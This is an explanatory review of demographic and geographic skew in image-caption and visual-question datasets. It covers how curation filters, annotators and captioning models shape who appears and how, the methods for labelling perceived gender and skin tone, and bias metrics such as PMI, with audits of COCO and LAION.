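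Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from 63 countries that records each household's income. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of the objects from homes with less than $200 a month and 62.4% of those from the richest homes. Training on the translated worldwide data narrowed this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points and raised accuracy on landmarks from around the world from 43.8% to 49.5%. The English-only model had mistaken Tehran's Milad Tower for the CN Tower in Toronto.

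Dollar Street and the landmark test measure objects and buildings, so they are indirect evidence about people. But a filter that discards pictures of poorer families' kitchens is likely to discard pictures of those families too.

The English-only model did better on the tests that developers use most. It scored 70.4% on ImageNet, against 68.2% for the translated version, and also matched COCO's photographs to their captions more accurately. Both collections consist mostly of Western pictures, so developers who choose a filter by these scores will tend to unintentionally choose one that removes pictures from the rest of the world. Pouget and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training on the worldwide data first and finishing with English pairs, which improved landmark recognition without lowering the ImageNet score.

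In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) looked at which countries remain in three widely used English-caption collections: DataComp-1B, CC12M and the English part of Re-LAION, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. They used a language model to identify any country referred to in captions that mention everyday things such as houses, cars and kitchens.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that gave a location. African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's frequency in the captions correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and only weakly with its population. In Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4%, so developers who keep Spanish captions can get pictures from the continent.

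These percentages exclude more than half of the captions, which gave no location. The true American share could be higher, because an American writing for American readers may not name the country, while a travel site would name Peru. A picture taken in Peru may also show a tourist rather than a resident.

Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem if the same filter is then applied. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) built a version of WebLI with 100 billion pairs, ten times the size of the original, and removed little except harmful images and private information. With the same amount of computing, a model trained on 100 billion pairs identified where Dollar Street photographs came from with 41.7% accuracy, compared with 35.9% for one trained on 10 billion. But when the researchers used CLIP to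 select 5 billion pairs with English text, the result was less culturally diverse.

More elaborate filtering may also make models more biased. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP-type models by how closely each linked social groups with pleasant or unpleasant things. Models whose training data had gone through more sophisticated filtering tended to show stronger bias. This is a correlation across existing models. The researchers adjusted for model size, design and amount of data, but the models also differ in other ways.

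### What developers disclose

Nearly all of this evidence comes from datasets that outsiders can download or from researchers inside the company that owns the data. Google's researchers have published the size of the company's WebLI dataset, its main filters and the results of training on different versions, but outsiders can't count the people in it.

Hong and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI had not formally described how it filtered the unreleased image-text pairs used to train the original CLIP. The model used to select data for LAION and DataComp was therefore trained on a collection that nobody outside OpenAI could inspect. The researchers added that many companies with commercial models don't publish how they collect their data, let alone how they filter it.

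Basu and colleagues faced the same obstacle in 2026 with two image generators, OpenAI's DALL·E and Google's Imagen. They expected some overlap between the generators' training data and the public collections but could not say how far their country figures applied. They released their code so others can run the same count on future datasets.

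## What captioners and question writers add

The makers of a curated collection usually pay people to write captions or questions about the photographs. These writers leave out most of what a photograph shows and sometimes add things it doesn't show. Both habits can affect some groups more than others. If writers described every man by his job and every woman by her clothes, the text would associate gender with work even in a collection with equal numbers of men and women.

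### What people choose to mention

*Understanding and Predicting Importance in Images* (Berg et al., 2012) uses what people describe in a picture as a stand-in for what they find important. It studies three kinds of influence: composition, such as an object's size and position; the type of object or scene; and context, such as how likely an object is to appear in a particular scene. Size matters for demographic skew because the average woman in COCO fills about half as much of the picture as the average man. If writers tend to skip smaller figures, they will leave out women more often than men.

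Writers also tend to name whatever a person is interacting with. For *Subjects and Their Objects*, Chen and Grauman (2016) asked crowdworkers to draw a box around that object or person in COCO photographs. Deliberate touching and attentive watching counted as interaction, but standing on the floor or carrying a bag did not. COCO's captions mentioned 80% of the boxed objects. Some of these objects were small, such as a frisbee that a boy was reaching for.

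The 80% comes from about 10,000 photographs in which the person appeared fairly large and at least four workers saw an interaction, so the rate is probably lower where the activity is less obvious. The figure still suggests that captions preserve many of the pairings between people and objects in the photographs. If a collection mostly shows surfboards with men, its captions will mostly mention surfboards with men.

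Descriptions of clip-art scenes also focus on what people are doing and feeling. Zitnick and colleagues had ten scenes for each written description, and measured which features of a scene best predicted the description it illustrated. The children's expressions were slightly more informative than their poses, and both were more informative than trees or hats. Writers usually mentioned a cat if there was one, but viewers who saw a scene for one second often failed to notice later that the cat was missing. What people write about is therefore only a rough guide to what they notice.

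### What the instructions invite

COCO's instructions told caption writers to mention things visible in the picture, according to Cafagna and colleagues. This discourages guessing, but writers still have to choose which visible things to include. Two writers could both follow the instructions even if only one mentioned a woman's skin colour.

For the HL dataset, Cafagna and colleagues wanted the opposite, and told workers to rely on their personal interpretation. One COCO caption describes a woman and a boy sitting in the snow outside a cabin. An HL worker who was asked what the people in that picture were doing there answered that "they want to have a good time together". "Want" was by far the most common word in the answers about motives.

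Other readers then rated how likely each HL answer was, and the average was 4.47 out of 5. This shows that people share the interpretations, but not that they are true, because the readers saw only the same photograph. The researchers also selected readers whose ratings agreed closely enough with those of people trained for the task, which would tend to exclude anyone with unusual views. A stereotype that most people hold could therefore get a high score.

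The instructions for VQA also encouraged guessing, but less directly. Agrawal and colleagues told workers that a "smart robot" could already recognise objects, places, poses and facial expressions, and asked for a question that would stump the robot but that any human could easily answer from the picture. They also tried versions with a toddler or an alien in place of the robot, but the robot version produced the most interesting questions. An obvious way to stump a robot that can already recognise all those things is to ask about something that takes judgement. Workers asked whether a person had 20/20 vision, whether someone was expecting company, and whether a man was likely to get mugged if he walked down a dark alley.

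Ten other workers then answered each question, under instructions to be matter-of-fact and leave out their opinions. But when a question was about someone's eyesight, they had little besides opinion to go on. A model's answer is scored as fully correct if at least three of the ten workers gave it, so a guess shared by three workers counts as correct even if nothing in the picture supports it.

Human answers scored lower on questions that drew more varied answers. People who could see the picture scored 86% on questions beginning "what color" but only 21.5% on those beginning "why". Part of this gap comes from wording, because the scoring required an exact match and people can express the same reason in many ways.

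### Twice as many questions about men

In *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets*, Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) examined five collections of questions and answers based on COCO photographs. To find questions about women and men, they made one list of words such as "woman", "she" and "waitress", and another of words such as "man", "he" and "cowboy". They counted a question as being about one gender if it contained words from only that gender's list, and excluded the rest, which left between 5% and 15% of the questions in each collection.

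The rule is simple to apply but misclassifies some questions. It leaves out a question about "the skier", even if the skier is clearly a woman, and it counts "Which teddy bear is for girls?" as a question about women. It also counts a question about what a skydiver would need "before he jumps", where "he" seems to refer to skydivers in general.

| Dataset | Who wrote the questions and answers | Questions about men for each one about women | Stereotyped examples found? |
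|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome | Crowdworkers | 2.0 | Yes |
| Visual7W | Crowdworkers; others checked that people could answer | 2.1 | No |
| VQA 2.0 | Crowdworkers; different people asked and answered | 2.1 | Yes |
| GQA | Software, using templates and lists of what each picture contains | 1.7 | No |
| OK-VQA | Crowdworkers; different people asked and answered | 2.0 | Yes |

Most of the imbalance in these counts probably comes from the photographs, as Hirota and colleagues suggest. Zhao and colleagues' figures for COCO give about 2.3 pictures of men for each picture of women. The four collections with human-written questions have lower ratios, 2.0 or 2.1, so there is no sign that the writers preferred to ask about men.

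GQA uses Visual Genome's pictures, but its ratio is 1.7, compared with 2.0 for Visual Genome's own questions. Human writers may have asked about men slightly more than the software that generated GQA's questions did. But the software could only use words from lists that people had made, so the ratios may differ only because the two sets of questions refer to people in different ways.

The answers are more skewed by gender than the number of questions. In VQA 2.0, "skateboarding" is the answer 835 times in questions about men and 60 times in questions about women, a ratio of about 14 to 1. There are about twice as many questions about men, so the answer is about 6.8 times as common per question about men as per question about women.

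Hirota and colleagues made a similar adjustment with a bias score:

score = m / (m + r × w)

Here m and w are the number of times an answer appears in questions about men and about women, and r is the number of questions about men for each question about women. A score of 0.5 means the answer is equally common for both, and a score of 1 means it appears only with men. For skateboarding, the score is 835 / (835 + 2.05 × 60), or about 0.87.

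This adjustment removes the effect of having more questions about men, but not the effect of what the photographs show men and women doing. Skateboarding is easy to see, so a worker who gives that answer is probably reporting what is in the picture. If COCO has many more photographs of men on skateboards than of women, the answers could be skewed this way even if the workers added nothing. To measure the workers' contribution, a researcher would also need to know how many men and women are skateboarding in the photographs.

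"Blonde" is harder to interpret. Its share of answers is about four times as high for questions about women as for questions about men. COCO may contain more fair-haired women than fair-haired men, or workers may ask about women's hair more often. Spelling could also contribute, because some people write "blonde" for women and "blond" for men.

OK-VQA divides its questions into ten topics. Science, vehicles and sports lean most towards men. Cooking, weather, and a category that combines geography, history, language and culture lean towards women. But only 443 of the questions are about women, an average of 44 per topic, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

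### Answers that the picture can't support

Writers' assumptions are easier to see when the picture doesn't contain the answer. One VQA 2.0 question asks what two women are talking about, and the workers' answers include "men", "hair" and "shopping", as well as "food" and "unknown". Another asks what a man is looking at outside the frame, and the answers include "girl" and "woman" along with "window" and "car". A Visual Genome worker explained that a woman was surfing "to burn off calories".

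Hirota and colleagues looked through more than 300 examples from each collection and found that stereotyped answers tended to appear with questions like these. Sometimes the question itself contains the assumption, as in "Is she a mother or coach?", which offers only two roles.

They found no stereotyped examples in GQA or in Visual7W, whose makers filtered out questions that people couldn't answer from the picture. This suggests that checking whether a question is answerable removes many stereotypes, but the collections differ in other ways too. GQA's software, for example, can only use words from its lists. Even if the 300 examples were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 1% and still plausibly produce none. The researchers don't estimate how common stereotyped answers are in the other three collections.

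Even uncommon answers could matter if models learn to rely on the wording of a question. In 2015, Agrawal and colleagues trained a model on the questions and answers without the pictures, and it scored about 50%. Their best model, which used the pictures, scored about 58%. A model that can score this well without pictures could learn to associate the word "women" with shopping from the text alone.

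Caption writers also guess at things the image doesn't show. The Flickr30K dataset has more than 30,000 photographs, each with five crowdsourced descriptions. *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset* (van Miltenburg, 2016) showed that these descriptions go beyond the information in the image, contrary to what researchers had assumed. In one photograph, a man with crossed arms and a young woman stand looking at each other. One writer described just that, but others called the man a boss or manager and the woman his employee, and one wrote that he was scolding her.

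Van Miltenburg sorted such guesses into six kinds: what people are doing, their ethnicity, the event they are attending, their goals, their relationships, and their status or occupation. For example, writers described older people with children as parents and a man in a workshop as a graphic designer. He found the examples by browsing, so they show the variety of guesses but not how common each kind is. The boss example also can't show how much gender influenced the writers, because the man's crossed arms may have made him look in charge. The writers might have called a woman in the same pose the boss too.

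### Whose race gets mentioned

For one group, babies, van Miltenburg compared the descriptions with the photographs. He searched the Flickr30K descriptions for phrases such as "white baby" and "Asian baby", then sorted by hand all 697 pictures whose descriptions contained the word "baby". He found 504 pictures of white babies, 66 of Asian babies and 36 of Black babies. The rest had no baby or fitted none of these groups.

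At least one writer mentioned race or skin colour for 5 of the 504 white babies (about 1%), 3 of the 66 Asian babies (about 5%) and 4 of the 36 Black babies (about 11%). The smaller number of Asian and Black babies in the photographs can't explain this difference, since each rate is a share of that group's own pictures.

This is better evidence about writers than a word count alone, but writers mentioned race for only 12 babies. Still, a gap this large between white babies and the others would rarely arise by chance. The search would have missed less direct phrases, such as "a baby with dark skin". Writers also did not mention race for most of the Asian and Black babies.

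Hirota and colleagues' figures for race reflect both the question writers and the photographs. The researchers looked at questions containing "race" or "ethnicity", of which VQA 2.0 has only 799, and removed the answer "horse" because some questions were about horse races. "White" or "Caucasian" was the answer 3.45 times as often as "Black" or "African", which they interpret as underrepresentation of Black people.

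The photographs may be more skewed than these answers. Hirota and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues' finding that COCO has 9.2 times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people. If the two ratios are comparable, workers asked about race disproportionately often when the person was Black, which would fit the pattern for babies. The comparison is rough because skin tone is not the same as race, and one ratio is of answers while the other is of pictures.

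Some of the answers also reflect an American point of view. When workers gave a nationality for people whom others had labelled Black or African, they gave American about 65% of the time. Van Miltenburg noticed the same habit in Flickr30K, where writers called many dark-skinned people African-American regardless of where the photograph was taken. One worker gave a person's race as white from a picture that showed only fingertips.

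Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025), in *Introducing MARB*, attribute unequal mentions of race to reporting bias, people's tendency to leave out what seems obvious. English writers mention green bananas more often than yellow ones because most readers already assume bananas are yellow. Similarly, a writer who thinks of children as white by default may write "a little girl" for a white child and "an Asian girl" for an Asian one.

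News writers share this habit with paid captioners. In 20 billion words of online news, mostly from American sources, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez found "Black" before about 1.6% of uses of "woman" and "white" before about 0.5%, although white women greatly outnumber Black women in the United States. The descriptors for Asian, Black and Hispanic people were also more common before "woman" than before "man".

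### When a model writes the captions

Captions written by models now replace much of the human text and alt text in training data. A captioning model that learned from people's descriptions could copy what they leave out as well as what they mention. Because a single model can write millions of captions, one pattern in its writing could recur throughout an entire collection, whereas human writers differ from one another.

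Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez tested whether language models have learned reporting bias. They took 28,500 English sentences containing "a person", "a woman" or "a man", and made new versions by adding a description, such as "an Asian woman". They then measured how predictable each sentence was for each model, with and without the description. If a sentence is more predictable with "Asian" added than with "white" added, the model has learned that writers mention "Asian" more readily than "white".

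Tests of three language models on race and three others on sexuality and gender identity found signs of the same reporting bias as in human text. The models were more likely to mention race or queerness in sentences about women, and the effect was especially strong for Asian women. These models were trained only on text, so this is indirect evidence about captioning models. But many captioning models contain a language model, which could introduce this bias even if the captions used in later training treated every group alike.

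Automatically generated captions can also make a human guess look like a fact. Cafagna and colleagues created captions for HL this way, combining the workers' answers about place, action and motive into a short narrative. Someone reading only the combined caption can't tell that the place may be visible in the photograph while the motive was a worker's interpretation.

Researchers could test a captioning model directly by repeating van Miltenburg's baby count with photographs of known groups and comparing how often the model mentions race for each. Clip-art scenes would allow a cleaner test, because a researcher could swap the boy for the girl and keep everything else the same, including pose and expression. Any other consistent difference between the two sets of descriptions, such as in the child's motives, would have to come from the writer, whether a person or a model.

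## How skew is measured

To measure demographic skew, researchers need a label for each person and a formula that turns the labels into a number. The same dataset can look more or less skewed depending on which labels and formula they choose.

### Who assigns the labels

*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi et al., 2023) lists four sources of labels: the people in the pictures, hired annotators, captions and software. Only the people pictured can say how they identify, but asking them is expensive, and it is impossible for the millions of people in a web-scraped collection. Most audits therefore rely on perceived attributes.

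PHASE (Perceived Human Annotations for Social Evaluation) is a set of hand-made labels for images from Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million web images with alt text. To make it, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023, *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*) ran a person detector on part of the collection, kept people who filled more than 5,000 pixels, and checked the detections by hand. This left 35,347 people in 18,889 images.

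Three crowdworkers labelled each person's age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity. They saw only a crop of the person, so that a kitchen or a football pitch in the background wouldn't influence them. They saw the whole picture when labelling emotion and activity. Every question had an "unsure" option.

A "woman" label in PHASE means at least two of the three workers chose it. The workers had no option for someone who is neither a man nor a woman. For MIAP, Schumann and colleagues used "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" and "unknown" to make clear that the labels describe appearance. They left out "non-binary" because an observer can't see a person's gender identity.

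### What agreement shows

PHASE's workers agreed much more about some attributes than others:

| Attribute | Options besides "unsure" | All three workers agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| Skin tone, lighter or darker | 2 | 80.0% | 0.59 |
| Age | 5 | 48.8% | 0.44 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 50.9% | 0.41 |
| Skin tone, six types | 6 | 27.1% | 0.24 |

Fleiss' kappa compares the workers' agreement with the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Correcting for chance matters for skin tone because about 80% of the people in PHASE have the "lighter" label. Two workers who guessed in those proportions would agree about two-thirds of the time, so even frequent agreement gives a fairly modest kappa.

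High agreement shows that the workers perceived people in the same way, but their labels could still be wrong. About 74% of the 84 workers who answered a survey about themselves were from the United States, and Garcia and colleagues suggest that similar backgrounds may have raised the agreement about ethnicity. Even gender is harder to label for some people than for others. When Zhao and colleagues collected their COCO labels, workers disagreed most often about children, people with obscured faces, and people who didn't fit gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair.

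Another problem with race categories is that the usual lists mix race with region and culture. PHASE's list includes "Black", "White", "Latino" and "Middle Eastern". Girrbach and colleagues had two people label the same 648 images using a similar list, and the annotators often disagreed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.654, which the researchers think is higher than in other studies because they had chosen the images by a classifier's labels. The classifier's agreement with the annotators was almost as high (0.638), so the categories themselves cause much of the uncertainty.

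### Skin-tone scales

The six skin types in PHASE come from the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It originally had four types and took account of hair, eyes and history of sunburn. Types V and VI were added later to include more people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. Critics say the scale still has too few darker tones. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a newer scale with ten tones, based on how skin looks.

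More tones allow finer measurement but make exact agreement harder. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had additional annotators check 1,000 people on the Monk scale. Annotators chose exactly the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one step 88% of the time. They disagree partly because strong light can make a person with the darkest tone, 10, look like a 3. *Skin Deep* (2023) suggests that annotators may also agree less about patches of skin than about pictures with faces.

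Researchers often count Fitzpatrick types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker, so a one-step disagreement about a person's skin type changes their group only if it is between types 3 and 4.

Annotators can also disagree systematically by region. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues asked five professional photographers in India and five in the United States to label the same pictures. For one person pictured, the Indian photographers mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans 5 to 7. A larger test with annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana also found differences between regions, although annotators within each region agreed closely. The same collection could therefore be rated lighter or darker depending on where its annotators live.

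Adding annotators from the same place would not fix this. The researchers recommend ten ratings per image instead of the usual three, with two from each of five regions. When they combined annotators from all five regions, the median label was within one step of Monk's own label for 18 of 19 people.

### When software assigns the labels

A classifier can label millions of people, but its errors affect the estimated share of each group. Dulhanty and Wong (2019), in *Auditing ImageNet*, used one to estimate that 41.6% of the faces in ImageNet's main training set were female. They tested it on a benchmark with known genders and a range of skin tones, where it labelled every man correctly but only 84% of the women and 69% of the darker-skinned women.

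At those error rates, a collection with equal numbers of men and women would appear to be about 42% female, almost exactly what Dulhanty and Wong found for ImageNet. Much of the apparent skew could therefore have come from the classifier. ImageNet may still have been skewed, because the classifier's errors were more even on a second test, where a balanced collection would have appeared to be about 47% female. Dulhanty and Wong acknowledged that their labels would be biased and presented them as a baseline for later work. Newer classifiers are more accurate, but researchers still need to know the error rate for each group before they can interpret a small gap.

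### The case against labelling people

Labelling strangers by gender and race can do harm even when the purpose is to find bias. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis treats fluid categories as fixed, which harms some people, including those who are non-binary. Schumann and colleagues describe a trade-off between making fairness analysis possible and perpetuating a binary definition of gender. The labels could also help someone build profiling software, and the people in the photographs usually have no say in whether they are labelled.

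Garcia and colleagues call demographic labels essential for measuring how unbalanced a dataset or a model's output is. For some purposes, perceived attributes are also the right ones to label. To test whether a captioning model treats people differently because of how they look, a researcher needs to know how they look to an observer, regardless of how they identify.

This is a good argument for counting groups, but a weaker one for publishing a label for each person. Some researchers have limited what they release. Girrbach and colleagues provide gender and race labels only on request and say the labels are not for surveillance or profiling. The released version of MIAP gives no gender for anyone labelled young. These limits reduce the risk of misuse, but the categories are still narrow. An audit that uses only "man" and "woman" can't show whether non-binary people are missing from a collection.

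### Group share and relative change

A small invented collection illustrates the formulas. It has 1,000 images, and 600 of them show people, so the people share is 60%. Those 600 break down by gender: 300 show only men, 200 only women and 100 both. The word "surfing" appears in the captions of 40 men-only images and 10 women-only images, and in no others.

Girrbach and colleagues measure associations using only images that show a single gender. Here that leaves 500 images, and men's group share is 300/500, or 60%. This is the baseline. Among the 50 surfing images, men's share is 80%. The relative change compares the two:

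relative change = (share among surfing images − baseline share) / baseline share

The relative change is (0.8 − 0.6)/0.6, or +33%, for men and (0.2 − 0.4)/0.4, or −50%, for women. At the baseline shares, 30 surfing images would show men and 20 would show women, but the actual numbers are 40 and 10. Both percentages reflect the same ten-image shift, which looks bigger for women because ten is a larger fraction of 20 than of 30.

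The size of a group also limits its relative increase. If every surfing image showed men, their relative change would be +67%, while the maximum for women is +150%. Relative increases are therefore not directly comparable between small and large groups.

### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a group and a word occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

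PMI = ln( p(group, word) / (p(group) × p(word)) )

Men and surfing occur together in 40 of the 500 images, a probability of 0.08. If they were unrelated, the probability would be 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is zero when there is no association, is therefore ln(0.08/0.06) = 0.29 for men and ln(0.02/0.04) = −0.69 for women.

When both measures are calculated from the same images, PMI is the natural logarithm of one plus the relative change. PMI is therefore symmetric for proportional increases and decreases, so doubling gives +0.69 and halving gives −0.69.

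PMI depends on which images are in the total. If the calculation used all 1,000 images, including the 400 without people, PMI would be 0.98 for men and 0 for women, and surfing would no longer seem negatively associated with women. The gap between men and women is 0.98 in both calculations, so it is a safer figure to compare. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of gap to rank labels by how strongly they are associated with one gender.

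They also found that the choice of formula can change the ranking almost completely. They applied several formulas to labels that a classifier had given to images in Open Images. Only seven of the 100 most skewed labels by a close variant of PMI were also in the top 100 by the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, another measure of overlap.

In PHASE, workers chose "sports" as the activity for 26.9% of men and 5.1% of women, and "posing" for 42.8% of women and 21% of men. The gap is 21.8 percentage points for both activities, but men are about 5.3 times as likely as women to have the sports label, while women are only about twice as likely as men to have the posing label. A measure based on subtraction therefore rates the two as equally skewed, while PMI rates sports as much more skewed.

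Aka and colleagues recommend normalised PMI, which divides PMI by −ln p(group, word), because it makes common and rare labels easier to compare. It ranges from −1 to 1. In the surfing example it is 0.11 for men and −0.18 for women.

### Prominence

The other measures give the same weight to a face that fills the frame and one in the background. *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (Arnold and Küpfer, 2024) describes two simple measures of prominence: an object's area divided by the image's area, and the distance from the object's centre to the image's centre. Researchers usually take a person's area from the rectangular box that a detector or annotator draws around the person.

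If a surfer's box is 200 by 300 pixels in a photograph of 1,000 by 800, it covers 7.5% of the picture. If the box's centre is 300 pixels from the middle of the picture, it is about 47% of the way to a corner. Scaling the distance makes photographs of different sizes comparable. Garcia and colleagues reported areas and distances in pixels, so their averages may partly reflect image size. In PHASE, they found little difference in prominence between men and women, unlike in COCO, but lighter-skinned people had larger boxes than darker-skinned people.

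A bounding box is a rough measure of a person's size, since it grows when the person spreads their arms. Size and position also leave out focus and contrast, which affect what viewers notice. As more complex alternatives, Arnold and Küpfer suggest estimating how far each object is from the camera or using a model that predicts which areas stand out. They tested such a model by adding or removing an object in seven protest photographs and tracking the eyes of 54 people. Viewers looked more at the areas where the model predicted a larger increase in prominence. This supports the model, but the experiment did not test size and position on their own.

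### What the numbers leave out

PMI does not account for the number of images it is based on, as *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence* (2013) points out. If the surfing collection were a tenth of the size, with four men-only surfing images and one women-only, every share and PMI value would be the same. But if surfing had nothing to do with gender, the chance of at least four of the five images showing men would be about one in three, while the chance of at least 40 of 50 doing so would be only about 0.2%.

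*On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021) shows that an odds ratio approximates the PMI gap and gives a margin of error. In the full example, the odds of a surfing caption are 2.9 times as high for men as for women, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 6. In the smaller collection, the ratio is the same, but the interval runs from about 0.3 to 28, so the data fit a strong association in either direction. When comparing datasets with models, Girrbach and colleagues avoid the most uncertain estimates by using only words that appear at least 100 times.

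Leaving out images with both genders can also change the result. Suppose 30 of the 100 mixed images also had "surfing" in their captions. Women would then appear in 40 of the 80 surfing images, or 50%, which is also their share of all the images with people. By this count, women are not underrepresented in surfing, although the single-gender images still give −50%. Neither figure shows who was on the surfboard. Zhao and colleagues kept more of these images by labeling each with the gender of the largest person, unless someone of the other gender was more than half as large.

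Unclear labels distort comparisons between datasets that have different shares of them. Garcia and colleagues concluded that Conceptual Captions is more skewed by gender than COCO because its gap between men and women is 28.5 percentage points, compared with 23.7 in COCO. But Zhao and colleagues' annotators were unsure about the gender of 26.6% of the people in COCO, which lowers the percentages for both men and women and narrows the gap. Among people with a gender label, men make up about 67% in COCO and 64% in Conceptual Captions, so COCO is slightly more skewed. Excluding unclear labels also reverses the order for skin tone.

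Forcing annotators to choose a gender isn't a good solution. Wang and colleagues looked at images in which the person's gender was probably impossible to tell, because the person was tiny or software found no face. Of those that had a gender label anyway, 77% in COCO and 69% in Open Images were labeled male. The researchers concluded that annotators treat "male" as the default. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because men already make up about 69% of COCO's single-gender images and 65% of the gendered boxes in the original labels for MIAP's sample of Open Images.

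The COCO labels in that comparison came from captions. This method labels an image as showing a man if at least one caption contains "man" and none contains "woman". Zhao and colleagues checked 5,413 images labelled this way. Their workers agreed with 66.3% of the labels and contradicted only 1.4%. They couldn't reliably assign a single gender to the other images, for example because the person was too small. But of the 10,780 images that the workers could label, the captions gave the right gender for only a third, because they often didn't give one.

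These omissions would matter if they differed between groups. If writers called every female surfer a "woman" but half of the men just "surfer", the surfing example would be counted as 20 images of men and 10 of women. Men's share would fall from 80% to 67%, although the photographs were the same. Writers may also leave out the activity, so a photograph of a woman surfing could have a caption that says only "a woman at the beach". *Visual Identification of Problematic Bias in Large Label Spaces* (2022) warns against assuming that something is absent from an image because it has no label.

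## What audits of COCO and LAION-400M found

Zhao and colleagues paid people to label gender and skin tone in COCO. Girrbach and colleagues used software to label nearly all of LAION-400M, which has more than 9,000 times as many images as the part of COCO that Zhao's team examined. Both teams found more men than women, and far more light-skinned or White people than anyone else, but the margins were quite different in the two datasets.

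### Who appears in COCO

Zhao and colleagues worked with the 40,504 photographs in COCO's 2014 validation set, which developers keep back for testing. They included only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 5,500 pixels, because gender and skin tone can't be judged when a person appears too small. That minimum is just under 2% of a 640-by-480-pixel photograph, a common size in COCO. Applying it left 28,315 people in 15,762 photographs.

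Three crowdworkers labelled each person's gender and Fitzpatrick skin type, or chose "unsure". Each batch of 50 contained five people whose labels the researchers had already settled, and workers could submit the batch only if they got those five right. Most of the workers were white (77%) and male (63%), so the researchers checked whether the workers' backgrounds affected their labels. Pairs of workers from different racial groups disagreed about skin type no more than pairs from the same group, and the result for gender was similar, but this check can't detect a labelling tendency that all the workers shared.

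| | Share of people | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Women | 23.7% | 21.0% |
| Lighter skin (types 1–3) | 61.0% | 64.6% |
| Darker skin (types 4–6) | 8.1% | 7.0% |

Lighter-skinned people outnumber darker-skinned people by 7.5 to 1, but the ratio for images is 9.2 to 1. The ratios probably differ because an image usually takes the label of its largest person, so a darker-skinned person standing behind a larger, lighter-skinned one counts as a person but may not affect the image's label. No world census of skin tone exists to compare with either ratio, but a global ratio near 9 to 1 seems very unlikely.

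The gender gap is wider among darker-skinned people. Images of lighter-skinned people show about two men for every woman, while images of darker-skinned people show more than three. Darker-skinned women appear in 226 of the 15,762 images, or 1.4%, so a captioning model could do badly on all of them and its average score would hardly change.

A separate team, Jin, Li and colleagues (2023), later relabelled COCO for *You Only Learn One Query*. Trained annotators recorded the gender and apparent age of people throughout the collection, except those in COCO's smallest size category. About 65% were men and 35% women, close to the 2 to 1 ratio Zhao and colleagues found, so the surplus of men doesn't depend on one team's workers or size limit. Apparent ages clustered between 25 and 35.

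### Where people appear in COCO, and how large they are

Zhao and colleagues also found that lighter-skinned people appeared more often with furniture and other indoor objects, and darker-skinned people more often with vehicles and other outdoor objects. Sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes each appeared with lighter-skinned people more than 13 times as often as with darker-skinned people. There were only about 1,100 images of darker-skinned people, so the counts behind some of these ratios must be small.

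Overall, the settings differed only slightly between the two groups of images. The researchers covered every person and trained a classifier to tell the groups apart using only what remained. Its AUC was 55.4%, with a margin of error of nearly five points. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random image from one group above a random image from the other, so guessing gives 50%.

Settings differ much more between men and women. For *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to sort COCO images by gender, using captions to decide which images showed men and which showed women. They then hid parts of the images:

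- With nothing hidden, the classifier scored 93.4%.
- With a rectangle covering each person, it scored 70.8%.
- Given only a list of which objects were present, a simpler classifier scored 75.4%. Skateboards, ties and snowboards pointed towards men, and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears towards women.
- Given only the image's average amounts of red, green and blue, it still scored 58.0%.

The researchers think colour helps because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. Part of the 70.8% comes from the covering rectangles, which reveal each person's size and position. Rectangles on a blank background were enough to score 58.0%.

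A classifier trained on COCO images with the people covered also scored above chance on Open Images, at 60.7%. The two datasets therefore share some of the pattern, though both take their photographs from Flickr.

Studies conflict on whether men or women take up more of the image in COCO. Wang and colleagues reported that men fill 26.8% of an image on average and women 13.8%, but Meister and colleagues found that women fill 18% and men 13% in COCO's training set.

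Wang and colleagues took their gender labels from captions, which could have inflated the gap they found. If caption writers tended to call a small male figure "a surfer" but a small female figure "a woman", small men would be left out of the calculation and the average man would look larger. But Meister and colleagues also took their labels from captions, and in their results the men are smaller.

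Guessing that tiny figures are mostly male would have the opposite effect, making men look smaller on average. Suppose 138 men and 62 women each fill 18% of their pictures, and writers also assign a gender to 100 unidentifiable people who each fill 1%. If they call 77 of these people men, the rate Wang and colleagues found in COCO, the averages become 11.9% for men and 13.4% for women. Such guesses could account for part of the gap Meister and colleagues found, but they can't have inflated the one Wang and colleagues reported.

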